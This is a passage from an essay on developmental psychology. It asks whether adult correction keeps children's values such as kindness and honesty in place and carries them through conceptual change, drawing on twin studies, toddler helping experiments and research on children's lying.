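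$$\frac{0.39}{\sqrt{0.69 \times 0.64}} \approx 0.59$$

Even so, many children changed rank over two years. The mothers' ratings suggest more stability, though some of it may come from mothers' settled opinions of their children. Neither figure shows whether the average child became kinder or less kind, because a correlation only compares the children with each other.

Children whose mothers had controlled them more forcefully at four and a half embraced adult values somewhat less at ten and twelve (the correlation was −0.33, and −0.27 for fathers). When the researchers combined the values questionnaire with the parents' ratings and the child's responsiveness to the parent, forceful control predicted worse outcomes among children who trusted that parent less, but made no detectable difference among children who viewed the parent more positively. The newer group, of 200 families, showed the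 same pattern for mothers at four and a half, but not for fathers. Effects in which one influence depends on another often fail to replicate (only 8 of 37 did in a large project cited in the paper), so the result for mothers is encouraging, though the failure to replicate for fathers is a reason for caution.

If the pattern holds, the effect of the same amount of correction depends on who gives it. Children who distrust a parent may resent firm control and reject the message, which Grusec and Goodnow described as a failure of acceptance. Years of correction from such a parent could weaken a value instead of preserving it. The claim that correction maintains children's values is more plausible if it refers to correction that the child accepts as fair.

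But the study compares more forceful parents with less forceful ones, not parents who correct a lot with parents who have stopped. The parents in both groups were generally gentle, and the children were mostly well behaved. We can't tell from families like these what would happen to children whom nobody corrected.

Children's own reasons give a different view of internalization. In *Why be moral?*, Sengsavang, Willemsen and Krettenauer (2015) interviewed 195 children aged 4 to 12, almost exactly the years in which Carey places the change to a simple biology. The children answered five questions about why they would want to do kind things, such as sharing, and five about why they would not want to do unkind things, such as making other children angry. On the questions about kindness, children mentioned other people's needs or feelings 2.05 times on average, rules 0.55 times and consequences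 for themselves 0.37 times. On the questions about unkindness, they mentioned consequences for themselves 1.37 times, other people 1.26 times and rules 1.06 times.

So children's reasons for not hurting others sound more like the result of correction than their reasons for helping do. Sengsavang and colleagues had expected this, because parents tend to enforce rules against bad behaviour. They also found that older children gave more internal reasons, which is some evidence that the value becomes the child's own during the same years that her concepts change. But older children are also better at putting their motives into words, and a child who sincerely says she doesn't want others to be hurt may still keep to that partly because people would object if she hurt them.

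### Children who shape their parents

Most of these findings are correlations between what parents do and how children turn out, and children's behavior can also affect what parents do. An irritable toddler, for example, may provoke forceful control and later break rules because of the same irritability. Richard Bell made this point in a 1968 paper, and Robert Sears had said something similar in 1951. Grusec and Davidov remark that researchers still need reminding of it.

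In *Individual differences in toddlers' social understanding and prosocial behavior*, Gross, Drummond and colleagues (2015) asked the parents of 325 toddlers aged 18 to 30 months how much they encouraged their children to be kind and to talk about feelings. Toddlers who got more encouragement were more helpful at home, according to their parents, and more likely to hand an experimenter something she had dropped, but they were less likely to share their toys with her. Gross and colleagues suggest that parents work hardest on sharing with the children who share least, in which case the encouragement would be a response to the lack of sharing rather than its cause.

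This matters for the upkeep claim because correction goes mainly to children who misbehave, so a simple comparison could make it look useless or harmful even where it does a lot of good. In the same way, people who take blood pressure tablets have higher blood pressure than people who don't need them.

Temperament is an obvious possible explanation, but the evidence on it is mixed. Gross and colleagues found no link between toddlers' fearfulness or shyness and their kindness. In their newer study, Herbert and colleagues strapped eight-month-olds into a car seat for a minute, rated how angry they became, and adjusted for that anger when they compared the children's conduct at four and a half. Forceful control by mothers was still associated with poorer conduct among the children who viewed their mothers less positively. This makes early irritability a less likely explanation, though a minute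 in a car seat can't capture everything about a child that might provoke a parent.

Researchers can also follow families over time to see whether the parents' behavior or the child's changes first. Pastorelli, Zuffianò and colleagues (2021), in *Positive Youth Development*, followed 1,107 families from 11 cultural groups in eight countries, including Kenya, Jordan, Thailand and Sweden, as the children grew from about 9 to 12. In most groups, children who had warmer parents at ages 9 and 10 became more helpful and considerate more quickly in the following years.

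An earlier analysis of the same project had found the opposite order. Children's conduct at 9 predicted the quality of their relationships with their mothers at 10, but the relationships did not predict conduct. Another analysis, with three rounds of data, found that parents' acceptance and children's conduct affected each other in middle childhood but not in early adolescence. The conclusion depends partly on which years and which statistical model the researchers choose. Influence probably runs in both directions, but nobody seems to have measured either effect very precisely. Warmth is also different from correction, so even findings that parents influence children's conduct support the claim that correction maintains children's values only indirectly.

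### Twins and the case against parents

In 1995 Judith Rich Harris argued that groups outside the family influence children's socialization more than their parents do. Sandra Scarr had argued a few years earlier that parents make little difference unless they treat their children in extreme ways. Harris relied heavily on studies of twins and adopted children, in which growing up in the same home seemed to do little to make children alike. She also pointed to the children of immigrants, who typically come to speak like their friends rather than their parents.

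Twin researchers divide the differences between children into a genetic part ($A$), a shared-environment part ($C$), and a remainder ($E$), which includes experiences that the twins don't share as well as errors of measurement. Shared environment means whatever makes children in one family alike beyond their genes. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If the three parts add up to 1, and both kinds of twins have equally similar surroundings, then the correlations within pairs are

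$$r_{\text{identical}} = A + C \qquad r_{\text{fraternal}} = \tfrac{1}{2}A + C$$

So $C = 2r_{\text{fraternal}} - r_{\text{identical}}$. Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.7 in kindness and fraternal twins at 0.5. Then $A$ is 0.4, and $C$ and $E$ are 0.3 each. If fraternal twins correlate at 0.35 instead, $C$ is zero, and sharing a home has done nothing to make the twins alike.

Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin (2006) applied this method to parents' ratings of prosocial behaviour in thousands of British twins between the ages of two and seven. Shared environment accounted for a large part of the differences at two and very little by seven, while the genetic contribution grew. Teachers' ratings at seven gave much the same result. Knafo and other colleagues later watched how toddler twins responded when an adult pretended to be in pain, and the contribution of shared environment also shrank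 with age.

This makes it harder to argue that some seven-year-olds are kinder than others because their parents correct them more. It also suggests another explanation of why values last. If children differ in kindness largely for genetic reasons, a kind child may stay kind because of her inborn dispositions, with little help from anyone. We can't tell from ratings of general kindness whether this extends to honesty, say, or to a rule about living things.

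However, the shared part doesn't capture every effect parents have. If a mother corrects one twin more than the other, the effect goes into the remainder. If children with an inherited hot temper provoke harsher treatment that makes them worse, the effect goes into the genetic part. And if the same correction affects two siblings differently because only one of them trusts their father, it won't make them alike, so the shared part won't include that effect either.

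There is a more basic limit, too. All three parts describe differences between the children in the study, and an influence that reaches every child equally creates no differences. In the previous section's invented model, a child whose parents close a share $c$ of the gap each month settles at a strength of

$$v^* = \frac{c}{c + 0.05}$$

Suppose half of all families close 18% of the gap and the other half 22%. Their children settle at about 0.78 and 0.81. If all other differences between children have a standard deviation of 0.10, differences in correction account for only about 2.5% of the variance, and a twin study would find almost no effect of shared environment, even though every one of these children would lose the value if correction stopped.

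The result changes if families differ more. If half of them close 10% of the gap and the other half close 20%, their children settle at about 0.67 and 0.80, and correction accounts for about 31% of the variance. Twin studies would probably detect an effect that large. If their estimate is small, someone who believes values need upkeep has to assume either that families differ little in how much correction they effectively give, or that teachers, classmates and others make up the difference. Dahl's families did seem to differ when their children were toddlers, which makes the second explanation more plausible.

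This fits Harris's view, but twin evidence also poses some difficulty for it. Twins usually attend the same school and often share some friends. If schools and groups of friends differed much in the values they taught, that should also make twins resemble each other, and the shared-environment part should be larger.

Grusec and Davidov argue that parents are central because they are there from birth, can watch their children continually, and have to live with the results, and because children usually can't end the relationship. These are good reasons to expect parents to try harder than anyone else, but they don't show that a child with different parents would have turned out differently, which is what Harris and Scarr doubted.

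Who does the correcting matters less for the upkeep claim, because a girl whose classmates keep her honest still depends on other people. Nearly all the twins in a British study also grow up among adults and children who disapprove of hitting and lying, and most hear that disapproval at home, at school and in stories. This shared disapproval can't make one pair of twins differ from another, even if it has a large effect on all of them.

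## Experiments that add, remove or contradict adult support

Researchers can vary an adult's support during a laboratory visit, though they can't have half the children grow up without hearing that hitting is wrong. They choose at random which children get encouragement or a reward and which have no parent in the room. This avoids a problem with comparing families, where the children who get more support are often the ones who seem to need it. In many of these experiments, an adult drops something and can't reach it, and the child can pick it up and hand it back.

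### Encouraging infants to help

In a 2017 experiment, Audun Dahl and colleagues encouraged some infants to help and left others to themselves. They encouraged infants by pointing out that someone had dropped an object she couldn't reach and asking whether the infant wanted to help her. According to Science News' *How to help your toddler be helpful (with caveats)*, encouraged infants aged 12 to 15 months helped twice as often as the others, and they kept helping more in several later trials without encouragement. Encouragement made no difference for infants aged 15 to 18 months, who the researchers suspect were already skilled helpers.

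The effect outlasted the adult's help, at least for a few trials, as it should if the help worked as scaffolding. So the experiment supports the acquisition claim for helping. It is weaker evidence on whether adult support keeps children helping, because the older infants presumably still got plenty of encouragement at home. A little more from a stranger might add nothing, even if the infants would have stopped helping without any encouragement at all.

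Adults can also encourage helping without mentioning it. Warneken (2015), in *Are social norms and reciprocity necessary for early helping?*, describes an experiment by Cortes Barragan and Dweck in which two-year-olds were more likely to help an adult after playing with her than after playing alongside her or not interacting at all. Most helping experiments begin with a warm-up in which the infant gets used to handing things to the experimenter. Infants help far less without one, according to *Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?*. So the "stranger" a toddler helps in these experiments is usually someone the toddler has just got to know.

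Vreden, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Helping Infants to Help*, had 273 mothers in rural Uganda, urban Uganda and the north of England ask their 16-month-olds to put three objects in a box. The Ugandan mothers were more insistent, while the British mothers relied more on reasons and pleas. Infants with more insistent mothers were more likely to help an experimenter who hadn't asked them. An earlier study had found this link in rural Brazil but not in urban Germany, where reasons and pleas predicted helping instead. Perhaps infants respond best to the manner they are used to, which would fit Grusec and Goodnow's point that a child has to see a parent's approach as appropriate. But these are correlations, and a mother may insist more with an infant who usually does as she asks.

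Vreden and colleagues also describe a comparison in which over 85% of rural Ugandan mothers expected their 18-month-olds to help, compared with 35% of English mothers. The Ugandan infants helped more, although their mothers reported that they requested, demonstrated and rewarded help less. Children who are expected to join in household work may need little explicit encouragement.

### Taking the parent out of the room

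Toddlers might help strangers mainly to please a watching parent, and earlier experiments couldn't rule this out because a parent was always present. Warneken and Tomasello (2013), in *Parental Presence and Encouragement Do Not Influence Helping in Young Children*, therefore tested 36 German children at 24 months, the youngest age at which children in their pilot tests were comfortable without a parent.

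For a third of the children, the parent urged them to help whenever the experimenter dropped something. For another third, the parent watched in silence, and for the rest, the parent sat behind a curtain in the next room. Once a child had helped five times, the experimenter dropped nine more objects, this time with no parent present in any group. The child now had to leave a ball pool, a rocking car or a big toy tractor to help. The children still helped in 84% to 92% of these trials, with no reliable difference between the groups. They seemed to know that the parent had gone, because when the experimenter later gave them a toy to show their parent, they all went straight through the curtain.

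Almost every child helped almost every time, which left little room for a difference to appear. Warneken and Tomasello made the task harder for another 48 two-year-olds by putting a barrier between the toys and the desk. The experimenter also stopped looking at the child after dropping an object, and reached for it only briefly. An assistant took the parent's role. In one group she ordered the child to fetch the object, in another she explained the problem and asked for help, and in a third she stayed away. The children later helped in 65% to 75% of trials, again with no reliable difference between the groups.

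But these groups were small. A rough calculation from the variation between children in the first experiment suggests that a parent's encouragement could have raised helping by as much as 11 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 27, compared with the parent's absence. The result is strong evidence against the idea that toddlers help only when a parent is present, since they would then have hardly helped when the parent was absent, but it is weak evidence that encouragement makes no difference. Warneken and Tomasello also ran the later trials only with children who had already helped five times, which excluded eleven children in the first experiment and eight in the second.

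Parents who stayed behind a curtain during the experiment had also had two years to influence their children before it. Warneken and Tomasello acknowledge that the children might already have internalized a norm of helping, although they note that theories of internalization usually place this much later. If so, the experiment would show that an internalized norm lasts for a short time without a parent, as did the tests in which Kochanska's team left preschoolers alone with forbidden objects.

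According to *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016), toddlers help whether or not anyone watches or thanks them, but preschoolers' and adults' helping depends partly on these things. So a four-year-old may have reasons for helping that she lacked at two, such as wanting others to think well of her. Her helpfulness could look steady from year to year even as it comes to depend more on other people.

### When rewards stop

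In an earlier experiment, reported in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008), Warneken and Tomasello rewarded some children for helping and then stopped. They tested 36 children in three groups. In the first, the experimenter offered a toy cube as she reached for an object she had dropped, and told the child who helped, "For this, you get a cube." The child could drop the cube into a machine that made it jingle. In the second, she thanked and praised the child. In the third, she took the object and carried on without a word. Once a child had helped five times, the experimenter stopped giving cubes and praise, and the child had musical toys as a distraction.

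The table shows how often children helped in the later phase of each of the three experiments. The tasks differed, so the percentages can be compared only within an experiment.

| Experiment | What happened in the earlier phase | Children | Later trials with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months, parent | Parent urged the child to help | 12 | 84% |
| | Parent watched in silence | 12 | 89% |
| | Parent was out of the room | 12 | 92% |
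| 24 months, assistant | Assistant ordered the child to help | 16 | 65% |
| | Assistant explained and asked | 16 | 75% |
| | Assistant was out of the room | 16 | 72% |
| 20 months, reward | Child got a toy cube | 12 | 53% |
| | Child got thanks and praise | 12 | 81% |
| | Child got neither | 12 | 89% |

The children who had earned cubes helped much less once the cubes stopped. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect. Someone who already likes an activity starts to see it as a way to get a reward and loses interest when the rewards stop. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that this can happen without a 20-month-old reasoning about her motives. Helping may become a way to get something she wants more.

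A group of twelve is small, but Richard Fabes and his colleagues found something similar in 1989 with schoolchildren. Rewards made the children help more at the time and less afterwards, particularly if their mothers reported relying on rewards at home. Neither experiment shows how long the loss lasts. A toddler who expected a cube and didn't get one may just have been waiting for it, and might have helped as usual the next day.

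The children who had no support in the earlier phase helped the most, so the reward seems to have made the children who got cubes depend on it. Without that comparison, we might take the cube group as support for the upkeep claim, because those children became less helpful when an adult stopped supporting helpfulness. Parents who pay a child for being kind could create the same dependence on a larger scale. If she behaved worse after leaving home, the decline wouldn't show that kindness in general needs upkeep.

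Adult support can also produce behaviour that never becomes a value. Warneken and Tomasello describe a 1979 experiment in which an adult trained four- and five-year-olds to share, using practice, praise and a model who shared. The children shared more while the trainer was there and went back to their old level when she wasn't. In a 1980 experiment by Joan Grusec and Erica Redler, praise made five- and seven-year-olds give more right away but did not affect what they gave later or in a different task. Only eight- to ten-year-olds showed a lasting effect, and only when the adult praised the child's character rather than the act. Children of that age may be better able to take "you are a kind person" as a fact about themselves and act on it after the adult has gone.

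### Permission to hit

Nobody in these experiments told the children that helping was wrong. A tougher test is whether a child would give up a value if an adult said she could. Psychologists, including Judith Smetana in a 1981 study, have asked young children versions of this question in interviews. BOLD's *Young children don't blindly adopt adult norms* describes a school that requires uniforms and forbids hitting. Children usually agree that both rules apply to everyone there. The interviewer then asks whether the rules would still apply if the teacher said nobody had to follow them, or whether they apply to children in another country. Preschoolers accept that the school could drop the uniforms, but insist that hitting would still be wrong.

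Interviewers also ask children to justify the rules. According to *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007), they note whether the child mentions harm, justice or rights, or says only that the rule exists locally or keeps things orderly. In the early studies, people's answers about clear moral offences differed systematically from their answers about broken conventions. *Social Domain Theory* attributes the difference to the acts themselves. Hitting someone hurts them whatever the rules are, but "professor" is in itself no better than any other form of address for a college teacher.

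So by preschool age, children take "hitting is wrong" to mean more than "the teacher doesn't want us to hit". Otherwise they would think hitting was fine if the teacher allowed it, as they do with breaking a rule about uniforms. This counts against a simple version of the upkeep claim, in which a child cares about a rule only as long as the adults around her enforce it. It also makes the translation claim less plausible for some conceptual changes, since a child who has her own reason for a rule can extend it to new cases herself.

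One could reply that adults taught the children to answer this way. The mothers in Dahl's study gave in more often over mess than over hurting, so a child could learn that only the rule about mess is negotiable. And the interviewer asks the child to imagine only that a single teacher has changed his mind. Her parents and friends still oppose hitting, and her memories still count against it. She might answer differently after a year in a school where people hit each other and nobody minded.

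Whole communities seem able to permit harm that a teacher can't. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* points out that most societies prohibit killing and assault but differ widely in how much harm they tolerate, especially against women and outsiders. If preschoolers in societies that tolerate such harm would also reject a teacher's permission to hit, many of them must later learn that some people are acceptable targets. They could learn this and still keep the rule against hurting people, if they come to think the rule doesn't protect those targets.

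### New rules about sharing

Helping to pick up a pen takes a toddler away from a ball pool for a few seconds, whereas sharing means losing something she wants, and young children are much less willing to do it. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a 2023 review, describes "marked selfishness" as the starting point in early childhood and notes that in several studies children shared less than some ape species do. Adults' messages should therefore matter for sharing if they matter anywhere.

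In *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2020) presented children in eight societies with different norms before the children chose whether to share. Children's responsiveness to new norms developed in middle childhood, from about age 6 to 12, and in much the same way in every society. During the same years, children's behaviour began to differ between societies. Adults in each society behaved in line with what people there judged to be correct, so the children were probably adopting the habits of the adults around them.

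A companion study, *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (2020), tested 603 children aged 4 to 14 in six societies. Children began to punish selfishness towards others at around the same stage, and this behaviour again developed similarly in each society.

Children may not need anyone to state a norm in order to follow it. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (2025) found that children inferred the local norm from a brief exposure and adjusted to it. The paper also cites research on the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania who often move between camps. Despite this movement, camps continued to differ in how much people contributed to a common pool, which suggests that people adapt to the camp they join. If so, a person's generosity could stay the same for years because her neighbours stay the same,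 and change within weeks of a move.

This is the best experimental support for the upkeep claim in this group, at least for how much children share and with whom. If one message from a researcher can change what an eight-year-old gives, her usual level of sharing probably depends to some extent on the messages she hears every day. But she may just have done what seemed to be expected in the game, without changing her mind about sharing at home. House and colleagues would have had to test the children again elsewhere, some weeks later, to find out which explanation was right.

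A new norm changes children's sharing, but a teacher's permission doesn't change their view of hitting. This may be because a child can see for herself that hitting hurts, while how many sweets she ought to give away depends partly on what other people expect. The comparison is loose, because one is a choice in a game and the other an answer in an interview. Some concern for others therefore seems not to depend on anyone's approval, though children learn much of how to express it from the people around them.

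Children become responsive to new norms while, on Carey's account, their basic concepts are changing. An eight-year-old may therefore be more open than a four-year-old to an adult who explains what being gentle with living things now requires. The same openness would also make it easier to talk her out of being gentle.

### Years of change and minutes of testing

The toddler experiments are far too short to test the upkeep claim directly. At the rate of loss in the invented model, a value would lose about 0.004% of its strength in half an hour, which no experiment could detect, even though the value would be almost gone after a few years. A short session can test whether a child needs an adult there at that moment, and two-year-olds mostly do not need an adult there in order to help.

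None of these experiments tests the translation claim either, because none measures whether a concept changes. The toddlers' helping may not involve the concept of need at all. In *Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?*, 18-month-olds helped whether or not the other person needed it, whereas preschoolers preferred to help those who did. A toddler may hand back a pen because she enjoys the exchange, while a four-year-old may do it because the other person needs the pen. If so, the behaviour continues but the reason for it changes, and part of what looks like a lasting value is new.

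Drummond, Paul and colleagues (2014), in *Here, there and everywhere*, review experiments that trained parents to talk more about thoughts and feelings. Their children came to understand emotions better, or reason better about other people's false beliefs, than children whose parents weren't trained. So adults can help a child rebuild her idea of a person, which the translation claim requires. These results don't show whether the children also treated people differently.

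Drummond and colleagues' study of 38 toddlers hints that parents' explanations may affect some kinds of helping. Children whose parents talked more about emotions while playing with them were quicker to help someone who was sad or cold, but no quicker to pick up something an adult had dropped. Tests that use dropped pens may therefore miss the influence of parents' explanations. But this is only a correlation. A better experiment would train a random half of parents, then measure both their children's concepts and their kindness over several years.

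## One value followed through a changing concept: the rule against lying

Honesty is a good test of the upkeep and translation claims. Adults tell children very early that lying is wrong, and children then take years to work out what a lie is. Psychologists have measured this change and have also studied when children become able to deceive and what adults teach them about it.

### What a child means by "lie"

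Adults mean something specific by a lie. According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, the early child psychologists Clara and William Stern defined lies as "consciously false assertions made for the purpose of deceiving another". Under this definition, a speaker who is mistaken isn't lying, and neither is one who knowingly says something false without meaning anyone to believe it. To apply the definition, a child has to think about what the speaker believes and what the speaker wants the listener to believe.

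According to MoralEdK12, a website on moral education, when Jean Piaget asked children what a lie is, the youngest said that lies are "naughty words". Older children said that a lie isn't true, and still older ones said that a lie is when you deceive someone. Applied strictly, these definitions classify the same acts very differently.

| What a girl does | If lies are naughty words | If lies are untrue statements | If lies are intended deceptions |
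|---|---|---|---|
| Swears | Lie | Not a lie | Not a lie |
| Names the wrong day by mistake | Not a lie | Lie | Not a lie |
| Jokes that she saw a dog as big as a house | Not a lie | Lie | Not a lie |
| Denies breaking a vase that she broke | Lie, if adults scold her for it | Lie | Lie |
| Points to the wrong cup to fool someone | Not a lie | Not a lie | Lie, or something very like one |

A child could therefore keep the rule "don't lie" from age four to ten but forbid herself different things at each age, as the rule becomes narrower in some ways and wider in others. But she shares the word "lie" with adults who already use it in the later sense, so they have an easy way to correct her.

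In *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), Piaget argued that young children treat rules much like laws of nature. Until about seven or eight, he wrote, a child doesn't separate physical laws from moral ones, and may think the sun stays away at night because it isn't allowed out. To the child, someone who says something false has told a lie whatever she meant to do, just as someone who trips will fall whether or not she was careless.

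Piaget thought parents made this worse by giving children orders whose reasons they can't yet understand, such as not to tell lies of any kind. In his view, children come to care about intentions mainly by cooperating with others. If he was right, parents help a child acquire the rule against lying but slow down its translation, and her friends do much of the translating. Friends can do more here than with a rule about living things, because even a six-year-old can protest that she didn't mean to say something untrue.

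Later researchers found that Piaget had put the change too late. According to the review in *When Honesty Meets Modesty* (Ma, Chen and Yik, 2026), children reliably distinguish lying from telling the truth by the age of four. In an American study of 3- to 13-year-olds, children blamed people less for unintended falsehoods than for deliberate lies, and the older ones gave more weight to intentions. But in a study cited in *The influence of mutually beneficial and self-beneficial situations on the lying behavior* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), only 44% of four-year-olds rated deliberate lies as morally worse than mistakes. Vendetti (2019) suggests that children draw on different considerations when they identify a lie and when they judge it morally. If so, a child might know that a mistake isn't a lie and still think it was naughty.

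### Teaching three-year-olds about other minds

The adult concept of a lie depends on the concept of a false belief, and researchers can teach children about false beliefs. Ding, Wellman and colleagues did this with children who never lied in a game (*Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, 2015). "Theory of mind" is the ability to understand that other people have their own beliefs, desires and knowledge.

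The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* describes the procedure. Each child chose a favourite sticker and was told she could keep it only if she won ten candies. She then hid a candy under one of two cups while a researcher's eyes were closed. The researcher opened her eyes, asked where the candy was, and looked under whichever cup the child pointed to, so the child could win the candy only by pointing to the empty cup. Forty-two children, all around three years old, pointed to the cup with the candy on all ten trials and lost every candy.

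The researchers randomly assigned these children to lessons about minds or, as a control, lessons about physical concepts such as quantity. Both groups had six sessions, one every other day. In a lesson about minds, an adult might show the child a pencil box and ask what was in it. After the child said pencils, the adult would open the box to show that it held something else, then ask what another person who hadn't looked inside would think was in it.

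Afterwards, the children who had learned about minds improved on questions about other people's beliefs, and the control group did not. The children who had learned about minds were also more likely to point to the empty cup, and this difference lasted more than a month.

The lessons probably taught the children more than a fact about boxes. In *Conceptual coherence in the child's theory of mind* (1996), three-year-olds who had lessons about desire and perception also improved on questions about false beliefs, compared with children who had lessons about number. They couldn't have memorised answers about beliefs from lessons about desires. So a child's ideas about the mind seem to be connected, and teaching some of them changes the others. Six sessions, one every other day, take only eleven days, whereas the change to a simple biology takes years. But these children may already have been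 close to the new understanding, which children typically begin to show at around four.

This makes Ding's experiment the closest thing to a direct test of the translation claim. Adults changed the children's concept of belief, which the rule against lying depends on, through lessons that didn't cover honesty. The children then began to deceive people, as the translation claim would predict if they had valued honesty beforehand.

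### Honest or unable to lie

The children may not have valued honesty to begin with. Ding and colleagues describe them as originally "unable to lie", which would mean they told the truth only because they couldn't do anything else. Tsoi, Hamlin and colleagues (2021) similarly say that children under four typically can't deceive others and need extensive training before they systematically use deception to win a game.

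Psychologists have disputed for decades whether children under about four can deceive. In *Small-scale deceit*, Chandler, Fritz and Hala (1989) watched 50 children aged two and a half to five play a hide-and-seek board game and reported results at odds with the claim that they can't. Children also tell their first lies at around two or three. But those lies are often simple denials, which are easier than sending someone to the wrong place, so a three-year-old might manage a denial without knowing how to win candy by misdirecting someone.

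The control group's results also suggest that the children had lacked the skill. Ding's team had both groups play the game again on six consecutive days after the lessons. According to Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children’s prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, both groups lied more and more, although the children who had learned about minds continued to lie more often. If the control group had been refusing to lie on principle, they abandoned that principle very quickly. Nobody had taught them about false beliefs, but they may have learned how to lie from repeatedly losing candy.

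It is also doubtful that the rule against lying applies to this game. The child can point without saying anything, so she isn't lying under either of the earlier ideas of a lie. Many adults wouldn't call it a lie either, because fooling the other player is part of hide-and-seek, just as bluffing is part of poker. A child could have cared about honesty both before and after the lessons and still happily pointed to the empty cup.

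The experiment therefore shows that good conduct can come from lacking an ability, but not that a new concept destroyed a value. Anyone who watched these children beforehand would have seen them act honestly on all ten trials, even though they lost out by it, and could have wrongly taken this as proof that they valued honesty. Developers could make the same mistake about an AI system that behaves well before training makes it more capable. Before saying that a child has kept or lost a value, we need to know whether she could have acted against it.

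A third group would make the experiment more informative. These children would get the same lessons about minds, and an adult would also explain that it is wrong to make people believe something false, whether by talking or by pointing. All the children would then get a chance to lie outside a game, such as by denying that they had peeked at a forbidden toy. If the translation claim is right, the third group should lie less than the children who only learned about minds. If both groups lied equally often, the explanation would have made no difference, and if neither lied much, the children had either carried the value across themselves or never needed to.

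### How much understanding minds matters outside the lessons

Children who haven't had special lessons also lie more as they come to understand false beliefs, but the link is weak. Wang, Gao and Shao (2024), in *Earlier false belief understanding predicts later lie-telling behavior in preschool children*, tested 104 Chinese children three times, four months apart, starting when they were about four and a half. In ten rounds of hide-and-seek for stickers, the children lied 4.2 times on average at the first visit and 7.0 times at each of the next two.

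Children who understood false beliefs better at one visit lied more at the next, even after Wang and her co-authors adjusted for age, language, self-control and family background. Lying at one visit did not predict understanding at the next. The effects were small. A child whose understanding was one standard deviation above average would tell slightly less than one extra lie per ten rounds four months later.

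Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021) got a different result in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*. They also tested Chinese children three times, about four months apart, starting with 97 children who were a little under four. Understanding false beliefs did not predict the children's later lying, but self-control did, as did understanding that people want different things and understanding that people know what they have seen.

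Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, found correlations of 0.17 and 0.23 between theory of mind and lying. Squared, these correlations mean that differences in understanding account for about 3% to 5% of the differences in lying. This isn't necessarily at odds with Ding's experiment. A child may need some grasp of other minds before she can mislead anyone, but whether she then does so depends on other things. These could include a value, but also how much she wants the sticker.

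The influence might also run the other way, from deceiving to understanding false beliefs. In a 2018 experiment, Ding and other colleagues taught children to deceive in hide-and-seek, and the children's understanding of false beliefs improved. But they tested the children just a day after the lessons ended, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the improvement was a short-lived effect of practice.

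### Polite lies at nine and ten

Inability is a less likely explanation for older children. Gao and colleagues studied Chinese nine- and ten-year-olds who told an awkward truth about a present. A research assistant gave each child something the child had ranked as undesirable, such as a garbage bag or a crumpled piece of paper, said she had chosen it herself, and asked whether the child liked it. The researchers recruited 115 children and excluded the 35 who politely said yes but later admitted to another assistant that they didn't like it. Some others dropped out, leaving 66.

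About half of these children, chosen at random, had a 40-minute lesson once a week for four weeks. They read and discussed stories about misunderstandings, persuasion, double bluffs and jokes, and a student teacher asked what each character thought and what the characters thought about each other. The other children read stories about physical events. The table gives the average scores. Polite lies were scored from 0 to 2 according to whether the child lied and could keep the lie up.

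| | Before | Two weeks after | Six months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of minds (0–8), lessons about minds | 3.88 | 6.47 | 3.81 |
| Understanding of minds (0–8), other lessons | 3.88 | 3.52 | 4.12 |
| Polite lies (0–2), lessons about minds | 0 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Polite lies (0–2), other lessons | 0 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

Gao and colleagues say the children could not at first tell a polite lie. That seems unlikely for nine-year-olds, since they only had to say "yes, I like it", and other researchers have found that three-year-olds do this. More likely, the lessons made them think harder about how the giver would feel, and kindness then outweighed honesty. If so, this study is better evidence than the hide-and-seek game that a richer idea of other people can change what a child is honest about.

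The effect was gone six months later. Gao and colleagues suggest that the children may have lost the gains because no one around them kept up the conversations about minds, which would support the upkeep claim. But the children lost the new understanding along with the new conduct, so we can't say that a value faded while the concepts stayed in place. They may never have gained much understanding, because the test used the same kinds of story as the lessons.

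### Lying less when nobody can tell

Even if lying increases as children learn about minds, at least some kinds of lie don't keep increasing. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *An experimental investigation of association between children’s lying and behavior problems*, had 275 Chinese children aged six to eleven think of a number between one and six, roll a die, and report whether the two matched. Each reported match won a token towards a prize such as a pen. Nobody else knew the number, so nobody could catch a child lying.

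An honest child would report one match in six rolls on average. The children reported 2.58. If a child claims a false match with probability $p$ whenever she misses, she will report

$$6\left(\tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{5}{6}\,p\right) = 1 + 5p$$

matches on average. Setting this equal to 2.58 gives $p \approx 0.32$, so the children lied about a third of the times they could have. More than half of them (57.5%) reported at least three matches, which only about 6% of honest children would do by luck.

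Older children reported far fewer matches than younger ones, with a correlation of −0.56 between age and reported matches. An eleven-year-old understands other minds better than a six-year-old and could lie more skilfully, so a lack of ability doesn't explain her honesty. She also can't be worried that the experimenter will catch her. This is good evidence that many children come to value honesty for themselves while their concept of a lie is still changing.

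This doesn't show who helped the children. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to moral awareness and self-control, and adults presumably had some influence on moral awareness. The researchers compared children of different ages at one time instead of following the same children as they grew up. Eleven-year-olds may also just care less about winning a pen, which could explain the decline.

The children who lied most also had more behaviour problems, according to their teachers, but only from about eight onwards. Among six- and seven-year-olds, the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. Frequent lying may be ordinary at six but a sign of trouble at ten, so adults may react more strongly to the same lie as a child grows older. Correction for lying would then not simply fade with age.

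### Parents who lie while teaching honesty

Adults don't set a consistent example. *Parenting by Lying* (Setoh, Low and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on lies parents tell to influence their children's feelings or behaviour. A father might threaten to call the police if his son is mean to his sister, or say a dead pet "went to live on a farm". In one study, about 78% of American parents and 98% of Chinese parents admitted to such lies. Parents who saw themselves as strongly committed to teaching that lying is wrong were as likely to admit to them as other parents. In another study, 90% of young American adults remembered their parents lying to them, but only 5% said it happened often.

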